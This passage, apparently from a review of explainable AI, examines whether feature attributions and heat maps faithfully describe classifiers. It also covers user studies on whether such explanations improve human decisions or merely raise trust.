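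The suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues also studied two features whose noise is only partly correlated. In the best linear classifier, the suppressor's weight is then the informative feature's weight times the correlation, times the ratio of the informative feature's noise to the suppressor's, with the sign reversed. If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has twice as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times as large as the informative feature's. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor importance in such cases.

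Deletion tests do not expose the problem. If a tester removes age, the model makes more mistakes, so an attribution that highlights age looks faithful.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains the effect in causal terms. Illness and age both affect blood pressure, so blood pressure is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Among patients with the same reading, the young ones are more likely to be ill, although age and illness are unrelated in the whole population. The paper also notes that published definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other. Its own definition includes features that are also informative in some other way.

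### Is the suppressor's score a mistake?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the answer. By that definition, the score for age is wrong, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats such scores as false positives.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of explanation require this definition. Without it, a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject a perfect model because its chart highlights age. A scientist might look for a biological link that does not exist, and someone looking for a treatment target might pick a feature that has no effect on the illness.

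The opposite view is that an attribution describes the model, and the model does use age. Changing the young patient's age effect in the file from −1 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to −1. This fits Janzing and colleagues' argument for independent fill-in, which concerns what happens to a program's output when someone changes one input by hand. A developer who deleted age because it was uninformative would damage the model.

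Haufe and colleagues reply that examples like this one make it unclear what "using a feature" means. If the patient herself were older and still ill, her reading and her age effect would both be higher, and the output would still be 1. The model depends on the age in the file, but it uses that number to keep a patient's real age from affecting the output.

Requiring an association for each feature also has a drawback, because some features are informative only together. *cc-Shapley* shows this with a small formula. To illustrate, suppose people get a disease if they have exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs independently in half the population. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so a method with the statistical association property would have to give both a score of zero. Yet together they determine who is ill, and scientists hope attributions will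 reveal this kind of interaction.

I therefore think the error lies in reading the score for age as evidence about the disease, not in the score itself. A developer can test separately whether a feature is associated with the answer in the data. If it affects the output but shows no association, it may be a suppressor or part of an interaction. The developer cannot tell from the model alone, because the same formula, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, would combine two pieces of evidence instead of removing noise if *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> were independent measurements.

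### The watermark study

A classifier can use a watermark on animal photographs as a shortcut if the watermark appears mostly on one class. If it is equally common on both classes, it carries no information about the class, though a network may still need to subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues tested whether heat maps distinguish these cases.

The researchers made three versions of their collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photos. One had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, another had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. Each score below is the probability that a network ranks a random dog photo as more dog-like than a random cat photo.

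| Watermark in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with half of each | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since their performance fell sharply when the watermark no longer indicated the class. If heat maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should have scored much higher in these networks' maps than in those of the other networks.

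Clark and colleagues made maps with the deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 for pictures with the watermark and around 1 for the same pictures without it, whichever collection the network had been trained on.

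They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained (*R*²). The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training or equally common in both classes explained only 2% or 3%.

Training mattered more when the networks trained without watermarks were compared with the others, which raised the figure to as much as 33%. But the watermark's importance scores were highest in the networks trained without watermarks, the opposite of what a developer looking for shortcuts would expect.

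Many of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, but edges were not the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but the gradient-based SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. This is probably because these methods multiply an effect by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so a bright pixel stored as a low number gets a low score.

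In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when brightness was no longer a clue. Every method except the deconvnet gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

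Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's importance depends far more on its visual prominence than on what the network has learned. Their results show that a developer could not have used these maps to tell which networks had learned the shortcut. They are weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the networks. A watermark may affect the score of a network trained without watermarks, and such networks did perform worse when one appeared. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class may have been subtracting it.

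The study also did not use the sign of the importance scores, which might have separated "evidence for dog" from other effects. It used one general type of network with default settings for the attribution methods, and did not include Grad-CAM or LIME.

### Shortcuts that heat maps have found

Clark and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response to a well-known success from 2019, when Lapuschkin and others applied LRP to a network that distinguished horses from cars and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was unevenly distributed between the classes, so the network could have used it as a shortcut. Many researchers took this as proof that heat maps can reveal what a network has learned. But if heat maps highlight bright watermarks anyway, the map might have looked much the same for a network that ignored the watermark's uneven distribution.

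Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier is a more convincing case, because they knew from its predictions that it relied on snow, and the patches LIME highlighted matched this. But they had built the classifier to have this fault, so they knew what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always indicated one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

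The four heat-map methods, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, could show that a faulty network relied on a tag or stripes when the tester knew about the cue and used pictures that contained it. They did worse with blur, which is harder to see. They could also highlight a cue that a normal network did not rely on. On pictures without the cue, the maps of faulty networks did not reliably show the fault.

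Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, but the maps did not help participants detect the fault when they did not know about the possible cues. Among participants who did know, only explanations that measure a network's dependence on concepts named in advance seemed to help, and only with visible cues.

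Results were also poor on an even easier test, which Bild describes in *You've Got Some Explaining to Do*. Researchers at MIT and Microsoft weakened the link between the original pictures and their labels and added large coloured rectangles that indicated the class. A network had to use the rectangles to do well, yet most of the attribution methods struggled to reach the 50% expected from choosing regions at random.

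A highlighted watermark is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier relies on it, but does not establish that it does. The test is usually a simple matter of adding or removing the watermark and checking whether the prediction changes. Thinking of the cue to test is harder, and a heat map can help with that if the cue is visible and someone looks at images that contain it.

### Does the sign show which way to change a feature?

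An applicant may take a negative score for debt as advice to owe less, and a negative score for income as advice to earn more. To read the signs this way, she has to know whether each value is above or below its baseline. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the difference between her value and the baseline then gives the feature's exact weight, but in a nonlinear model this can fail.

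Suppose a model has only one feature, *x*, and its output is *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x*. The baseline is a population whose values of *x* are spread evenly between −1 and 1, for which the average output is 1/3. An applicant with *x* = 1 gets an output of 0. Since *x* is the only feature, any complete method must give it the whole difference from the average, 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

Lowering her value slightly would reduce her output, because the slope of the function at her position is 2*x* − 1 = +1. At *x* = 0.9, for instance, the output is −0.09. She might still try lowering it because her value is above average and its score is negative.

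| *x* | Output | Attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.264 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −1.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 | +1 |

The attribution is correct as a comparison with the population, and a very large decrease would help her, since the output at *x* = −1 is 2. But the attribution doesn't describe the effect of a small change.

The top row shows that a low score can mislead too. The attribution is zero, but the output is more sensitive to *x* there than in either of the other rows. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of the eligibility rules for cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measure of patients' survival. Independent SHAP guarantees a score of zero for a feature the model ignores, but a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output.

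### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond unusual curves. A user may know the attribution for one input and want to choose between two descriptions of the model near that input, such as whether the output rises or falls as income increases by up to δ from its current value. She can use any rule to make that choice from the attribution.

Her rule has a specificity, which is the probability that it correctly says "rising" when the output rises, and a sensitivity, which is the probability that it correctly says "falling" when the output falls. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

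specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "falling" gives 0 + 1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee more. The theorem has these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, like Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent fill-in.
- The feature can vary on both sides of its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the interval the user is asking about. One training example there can be enough.
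- The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either description inside the interval and are made of straight pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks can do this, but linear models can't.

The proof relies on the model being free to take any shape outside the interval. Suppose the input is *x* = 0, the baseline is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the user asks about the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. One model rises through zero there and another falls through zero. For both to receive an attribution of +0.5, their average output over the baseline must be −0.5, which can be achieved by bending each line downwards outside the interval. The two models then behave in opposite ways inside the interval but have the same attribution, so no rule based on the attribution can distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any attribution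 value. With several features, they use models that depend on only one of them, and linearity ensures that the other features don't affect its score.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed across all possible models, so it does not show that the sign is wrong half the time in practice. That depends on which models are likely. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the simple family *ax*<sup>n</sup> − *x* at *x* = 1, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines where the average of *x*<sup>n</sup> lies between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. The evenly spread baseline in the example above falls outside that range, but it gives a similar figure of about 24% when *n* = 2.

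### Experiments on trained networks

Attributions might work better on trained networks than the theorem guarantees. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three contained small images. They computed attributions for 20 test examples per dataset.

For each example, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. For recourse, they checked whether the attribution showed whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more. For spurious features, they checked whether a large attribution, positive or negative, meant that the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

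SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but only on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

Part of this result comes from how the recourse test used the scores. It took into account the size and sign of the attribution but not whether the feature was above or below the baseline. Even in a linear model where more income always helps, SHAP gives a below-average income a negative score, which the test would count as a wrong answer. This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's lowest value as the baseline than with its average. No one can be below the lowest value, so the sign is then right for any linear model. A user who took the baseline into account would probably have done better than the experiment suggests, though the theorem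 still applies to her.

One can conclude little about ordinary heat maps from the image results of Bilodeau and colleagues, who treated single pixels as features and tested ten at a time. A person looking at a heat map wants to know whether something larger, such as an ear or a watermark, affected the classifier's decision.

### Does an explanation limit what the model does elsewhere?

A doctor who learns that low oxygen raised one patient's risk score may expect the model to treat similar patients alike. In their work on when explanations are informative, Günther and colleagues ask whether she has any logical basis for this. Their definition compares two sets of models:

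1. Start with all the models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep those that give the observed prediction for this patient.
3. From these, keep those that would also receive the same explanation.

The explanation is informative if, for some other patients chosen at random, there is some chance that the third step has ruled out at least one combination of outputs that the second step allowed. Ruling out a few models is not enough. For example, a decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero excludes trees that jump exactly at this patient's values, but the remaining trees can still produce every combination of outputs for other patients.

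The results below cover anchors and counterfactuals as well as gradients and SHAP. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above $40,000 and debt below $10,000", together with its precision. The precision is the share of applicants covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant whose decision is being explained. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user also knows that |
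|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A smooth function, even one with a limited slope | The slope can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP with independent fill-in | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or a continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |

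Two kinds of explanation are informative for trees of any depth. An anchor with no exceptions guarantees the decision for everyone it covers. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that every closer input gets the same decision as the applicant. But Günther and colleagues point out that software usually finds counterfactuals by a search that may not find the nearest one.

The result holds for SHAP even though its scores average the model's output over many inputs, because those inputs all share at least one exact value with the patient. Apart from them, the scores depend only on the model's average output. If features such as blood pressure have unlimited decimal places, a randomly chosen patient almost certainly shares no exact value with her. A deep tree can then give the other patients any outputs, by putting a tiny region around each of them, without changing her SHAP scores. A tree with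 at most *K* levels, however, has no more than 2<sup>K</sup> regions, and if they are all used to match the other patients, the tree can't be adjusted to match the scores too.

The same holds for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. Such models are the best case for SHAP, because it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Even so, knowing the exact contribution of an oxygen level of 91.3% does not narrow down what a level of 91.4% would contribute.

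Günther and colleagues proved that, for each uninformative case in the table, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative. For anchors, this holds if the rules do not overlap. Under this definition, a thousand SHAP charts cannot rule out any pattern of decisions for people outside the thousand.

The definition counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. But a bank's model is unlikely to have a special tiny region around each applicant, and someone who has seen a thousand similar charts may reasonably expect the next one to look like them. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future research, and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. Their proofs also assume continuous features, but loan files often contain yes-or-no entries, such as whether the applicant has a permanent job, and many applicants share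 exactly the same values for these.

Informativeness is also too weak a requirement to make an explanation useful, since an explanation meets it even if it limits the model's behaviour in only a tiny region.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a plain gradient is always reliable for a sufficiently small change, while Günther and colleagues found it uninformative for smooth functions. These results are compatible because, without further knowledge, the "sufficiently small" change may be smaller than any change the user cares about. With a limit on how fast the slope varies, the user can work out how far the gradient remains reliable. If the slope for income is 3 and can change by at most 10 for each unit of income, the output must keep rising for at least the next 0.3 units. Such a limit is an example of the extra information that Günther and colleagues recommend giving users with the explanation.

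### Choosing a question first

If the usual requirements do not produce scores with a clear meaning, one can instead start with cases where the meaning is clear and build the scores up from those. Taimeskhanov and Garreau start with a model that outputs 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside. Suppose income and debt both run from 0 to 1, and a bank accepts applicants with income between 0.4 and 0.6 and debt between 0 and 0.9. For an accepted applicant, they give income a score of 0.9, the width of the accepted debt range, and debt a score of 0.2, the width of the accepted income range. Nearly any debt would have been acceptable, so the decision depended mostly on income.

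A sum of many small boxes can approximate any continuous model. If the method is linear, and models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores, the score of feature *j* must then have the form

φ<sub>j</sub>(*x*) = ∫ *f*(*z*) dμ<sub>j,x</sub>(*z*)

This score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs over all possible inputs *z*, with weights μ that may depend on the feature and the person. Choosing an attribution method therefore means choosing the weights. Under the rule for boxes in the loan example, income's score is the model's average output for people with the applicant's income and every possible debt, with all debts counted equally.

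The weights can also follow the data, which changes the score in the blood-pressure example. If the average combines the young patient's age with everyone's readings, the age effect gets a score of 1. If it includes only the readings of people her age, the score is 0, because ill and healthy people are equally common among them. The second choice correctly shows that age alone doesn't help predict the disease, but it would miss the two gene variants, because the average output for people with either variant is the same as for everyone else. The user still has to choose which question the score should answer, though the framework makes that question explicit.

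### Querying the model

Many questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small rise in income would help an applicant, are easier to answer by changing the input and running the model again than by interpreting an attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs give a reliable answer to one such question, which is whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of the feature. The tester tries *n* random values within a range of width δ and reports sensitivity if the output changes noticeably for any of them. This never produces a false alarm, and it detects a change of at least ε with a probability of

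1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))<sup>n</sup>

With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the sensitivity, so five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take about 20,000 runs. A developer who already suspects the watermark can avoid most of these runs by removing the whole mark at once.

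Queries must use realistic inputs, or they have the same problem as deletion tests. Their results describe only the model, not the applicant's real chances of repaying. She also cannot run queries if she has only a printed chart.

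## Do these explanations help the people who use them?

Researchers have run many experiments on how well people use feature-importance charts and heat maps, measuring three outcomes. The easiest to measure is whether people like an explanation or say it makes them trust the model more. The second is simulatability, which researchers test by asking participants to predict the model's output. The third, which usually matters most in practice, is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

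An explanation can do well on one measure of helpfulness and badly on another. Loan officers might like a SHAP chart because it looks thorough, and might even learn from it to predict the model's score for a new applicant. But the bank also needs them to overrule the model when it is wrong, and they can predict a score without knowing whether it is right. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, cites evidence that the ranking of two explanation methods can reverse when researchers measure performance instead of opinions.

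### Advice with and without an explanation

The broadest evidence on how explanations affect people's decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants did classification tasks, and some of them got a model's prediction with an explanation, which was an attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples. Haag left out experiments in which people had to predict the model's output.

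The effects are standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual results (the standard deviation).

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

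If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, people who get a prediction and an explanation score about 5 points higher than people who work alone, but only about 1 point higher than people who get just the prediction. A company that compares its new system with unaided staff could therefore credit the explanations with a gain that comes mostly from the predictions.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias based on, for example, whether the researchers reported how they assigned people to groups. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the high-risk experiments. In the low-risk experiments, the effect was 0.05, which is not statistically different from zero.

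A small average could come from large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag found moderate variation between the results, but most of it came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and little variation remained. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more uniform, but there is no sign here of a large group of settings in which explanations help a lot.

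The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Haag puts heat maps and feature-importance scores in the same category, so the analysis cannot show which works better. A fair comparison would be difficult anyway, because people usually use them for different tasks.

### When heat maps help

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for image networks, published between 2016 and 2024. All of them measured how well people performed a task, and 47 compared performance with heat maps to performance without any explanation. Of these 47, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found that heat maps made performance worse. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another.

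The results depended on the task. In 37 of the 68 studies, participants had to think about the network, for example by predicting which label it would give. In 27, they had to think about the picture, for example by naming the species of a bird with the network's help. The other four included both kinds of task.

| What participants had to judge | How common benefits were | When benefits usually appeared |
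|---|---|---|
| The network | More common | When the network was wrong |
| The picture | Less common | When the network was right |

One plausible reason for this pattern is that a heat map can help people guess a network's answer without helping them find the correct one. Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" and the map highlights the snow behind it. The snow is a clue to the network's answer, but someone naming the animal has to reject that answer. If the map highlights the muzzle instead, the wrong label may look justified. Müller cites studies in which people with heat maps agreed uncritically with incorrect predictions.

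Heat maps least often improved people's decisions about a picture when the network was wrong. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the maps will help people catch a network's mistakes as they work. The results are more encouraging for developers who examine the network itself.

According to Müller, the choice of attribution method and display had surprisingly little influence on whether the explanations helped users. The mental demands of a task mattered more than its wording. For example, two studies might both ask participants to predict the network's label, but one may require them to notice that the network is biased and the other to understand why it confuses two classes.

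The counts ignore how large each effect was, and a study with many conditions has more chances to find a benefit or a harm by luck, so they do not mean that a heat map has a 55% chance of helping. Müller also set no minimum standard of quality, to cover as many situations as possible. Only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed.

### Predicting an image network

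Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured opinions, simulatability and mathematical scores for the same heat maps. They assigned each participant to one heat-map method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME) and analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information or communication technology. The network was ResNet50, and the pictures came from 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

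The participants read an introduction to heat maps, passed a short comprehension test and practised on two examples. Then, for each of the 12 classes in turn, they saw three pictures with their heat maps and estimated what percentage of the class's pictures the network would label correctly. They also judged which of six more pictures of the class, shown without heat maps, the network would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust on scales from 1 to 5.

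| Average result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heat maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the network | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust, but they did differ in how well they estimated the network's accuracy. Their estimates were off by 18.1 points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. On single pictures, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation. Asking these people how satisfied they were would therefore not have shown which method helped them most.

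Before the experiment, Kares and colleagues registered a prediction that a different method, Guided Backpropagation, would do best in both opinions and performance. They thought people find edges easier to perceive than surfaces.

Grad-CAM's advantage is small compared with the errors. An estimate that is 18 points off could put the network's accuracy on a class at 62% when it is actually 80%, a serious mistake for someone deciding whether to use the network. Kares and colleagues describe the judgements about single pictures as only slightly better than chance. After the practice examples, 96% of participants had said they understood how to evaluate a classifier with heat maps.

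Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may also come from how the maps were displayed. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's maps showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. Everyone could see the original picture above the map, but participants in the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the map to the picture in their heads. The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so its results rank the three methods without showing whether any of them helped.

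Earlier comparisons are inconclusive. Kares and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and others in which people did better in a game with Grad-CAM than with LIME. In another, by Khadivpour and others, people preferred Grad-CAM but predicted the network's output about equally well with both methods. That experiment had only 20 participants, each making five predictions per condition, so it could easily have missed a difference.

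### Do mathematical measures predict usefulness?

Some researchers hope that computed measures can partly replace user studies. Kares and colleagues tested this with seven measures. Insertion, deletion and monotonicity measure faithfulness. Monotonicity checks whether the class probability rises in line with the map's values as pixels are added back to the picture. Entropy and sparseness measure complexity, and average sensitivity measures robustness. The energy pointing game tests localisation by computing how much of a map's importance lies inside a box around the object.

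Guided Backpropagation ranked first on four of the seven, although people estimated the network's accuracy better with Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues then asked whether participants made better estimates for the classes whose maps had better scores. The table shows the statistically significant results.

| Measure | Best method | Better score, better estimates | Better score, worse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
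| Deletion | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation, LIME | |
| Energy pointing game | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | |
| Entropy | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Monotonicity | Guided Backpropagation | | Guided Backpropagation |
| Insertion | Grad-CAM | | LIME |
| Sparseness | Grad-CAM | | Guided Backpropagation, LIME |
| Average sensitivity | LIME | | Grad-CAM, LIME |

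In seven of the twelve significant results, maps with better scores were associated with worse estimates. Deletion and the energy pointing game were the only metrics that never showed this reversed relationship, but neither gave a significant result for all three methods.

These relationships are less certain than their statistical significance suggests. Everyone in a group saw the same pictures, so each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between the classes. If the network's accuracy happened to be hard to guess for two or three classes whose maps had good scores, that alone could produce a misleading result.

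The sparseness results also look odd. Kares and colleagues take a low value to mean a simpler map, but sparseness and entropy then rank the three methods in opposite orders. This would make sense if the software gives simpler maps a higher sparseness value. In that case, Guided Backpropagation would lead on five measures instead of four, and both significant results for sparseness would move to the "better estimates" column.

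Other researchers have also found that computed measures are poor substitutes for tests with people. Müller cites several studies in which measures of faithfulness did not match the results of user studies, and others in which an explanation's overlap with regions chosen by people did not match them. One of the cited studies, by Colin and others, found that measures of faithfulness did not indicate how well people could anticipate a network's predictions. Kares and colleagues note that Colin's study also found no link for the energy pointing game, which contradicts one of their own more promising results.

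There is no reason to expect a map's faithfulness to the network to closely match its usefulness to people. If a network relies on thousands of scattered pixels, a faithful map will show them all, and few people could use it to predict the network's decisions.

Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they consider the evidence inconclusive. The method's maps hardly changed in the randomisation tests, which is a strong reason for caution.

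### Reading feature scores

Experiments on feature-importance scores have tested which algorithm and which chart people understand best. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, compared LIME with SHAP. Their 46 participants had experience in data science or machine learning, and each saw charts from only one method. The charts explained how a neural network had classified Boston homes as low-, medium- or high-priced.

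In a trial run, participants relied on what they knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the five features F1 to F5. The test then measured more directly how well people read the charts, but it was also less realistic, because a loan applicant knows what "debt" means and will use that knowledge.

Participants predicted the network's answers about equally well with LIME and SHAP. They understood SHAP charts less well when a home was close to the boundary between two price classes. With both methods, their predictions improved when they also saw counterfactual examples and explanations of homes that the network had misclassified. This fits Miller's finding that people look for contrasts, since an explanation of one confident and correct prediction gives people little information about where the model would change its answer. However,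 only 24 people used LIME and 22 used SHAP, so the experiment could detect only large differences between the methods.

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the algorithm the same and compared the usual bar chart with two other ways of drawing SHAP scores for a predicted house price. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the average price to the predicted one. A force plot puts all the scores on a single line, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other.

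Two experiments with 546 people in total produced these results:

- People did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even on questions about adding up scores, which waterfall plots should make easier.
- They did worse with force plots in the first experiment, especially if they had not yet seen another chart. For simple questions, such as whether a feature was among the top three, the statistical model implies that a typical participant was right about 87% of the time with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot.
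- Redesigned waterfall and force plots, which 279 of the participants used, did not clearly improve the results.
- People who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the plain bar chart. In their experiments, people who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly, so opinions were a better guide to performance than in the experiments by Kares and colleagues. But the questions tested whether people understood the chart. A participant could answer most of them correctly by reading the numbers off the chart, without learning anything about how the model would treat another house.

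### Reading more than the explanation contains

By far the most common mistake came when Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. In response, 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall, but the correct answer was that the chart doesn't show which. As the example of the function *x*² − *x* showed, a feature can have a negative SHAP score even if increasing it would raise the output.

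Collaris and colleagues suspect that many people relied on common sense, such as the assumption that more crime makes a house cheaper. Such a guess may well be correct about the model, but it comes from what people already believe about houses, and they may think they learned it from the chart. If the model had picked up a strange pattern, such as higher prices where there is more crime, they would probably miss it.

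Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this kind of over-reading in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people explanations of two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it contained and another about something it left open, where the correct answer was that they could not tell. Participants also reported how confident they were.

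The experiment covered four kinds of explanation: the model's structure, a picture of which inputs lead to which outputs, a counterfactual, and feature importance. A counterfactual for a refused loan, for example, does not show how important each feature was to the refusal.

People understood feature importance and the picture of inputs and outputs best, but also misread them most. They had more trouble understanding counterfactuals and the structure of the model, but drew fewer unsupported conclusions from them. Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

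Xuan and colleagues deliberately chose models simple enough for the explanations to be exact, so these misreadings did not come from unfaithful explanations. A bank could therefore give an applicant a correct, easily readable bar chart, and she could still come away very confident in false beliefs.

Satisfaction surveys would not reveal this problem, because the people who are most mistaken may be the most satisfied. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits, or adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. The bank could print a line on its SHAP chart saying that the bars do not show what would happen if the applicant changed her income or debt. Researchers would still have to test whether applicants read and understand it.

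### Trust without accuracy

An explanation can also make people trust a decision more without improving it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

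| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

In the study, explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect. Courts have good reasons to treat people with respect, but this means that most of the increase in trust did not come from people checking the reasoning and finding it sound.

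The results do not show whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a wrong ruling, since the ruling was imaginary and the press release reports no measure of accuracy. An explanation that discourages someone from appealing saves her time and money if the ruling is correct, but keeps her from getting it corrected if it is wrong. Researchers could tell these effects apart by putting a mistake into some of the rulings and testing whether the explanation makes people more likely to appeal those and less likely to appeal the others.

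Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and others in which only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanation, or with randomly generated ones, found that explanations raised trust. According to Müller, heat maps have often increased the trust people report without improving how well people and the model perform together.

More trust is an improvement only if people place it in correct predictions. Users who are less accurate than a model will make better decisions if they follow it more often, even if they learn nothing from the explanation. But they need to trust it less when it is wrong. An average trust rating combines trust in correct and incorrect predictions, so researchers learn more by recording separately how often people accept each kind.

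### How far the experiments reach

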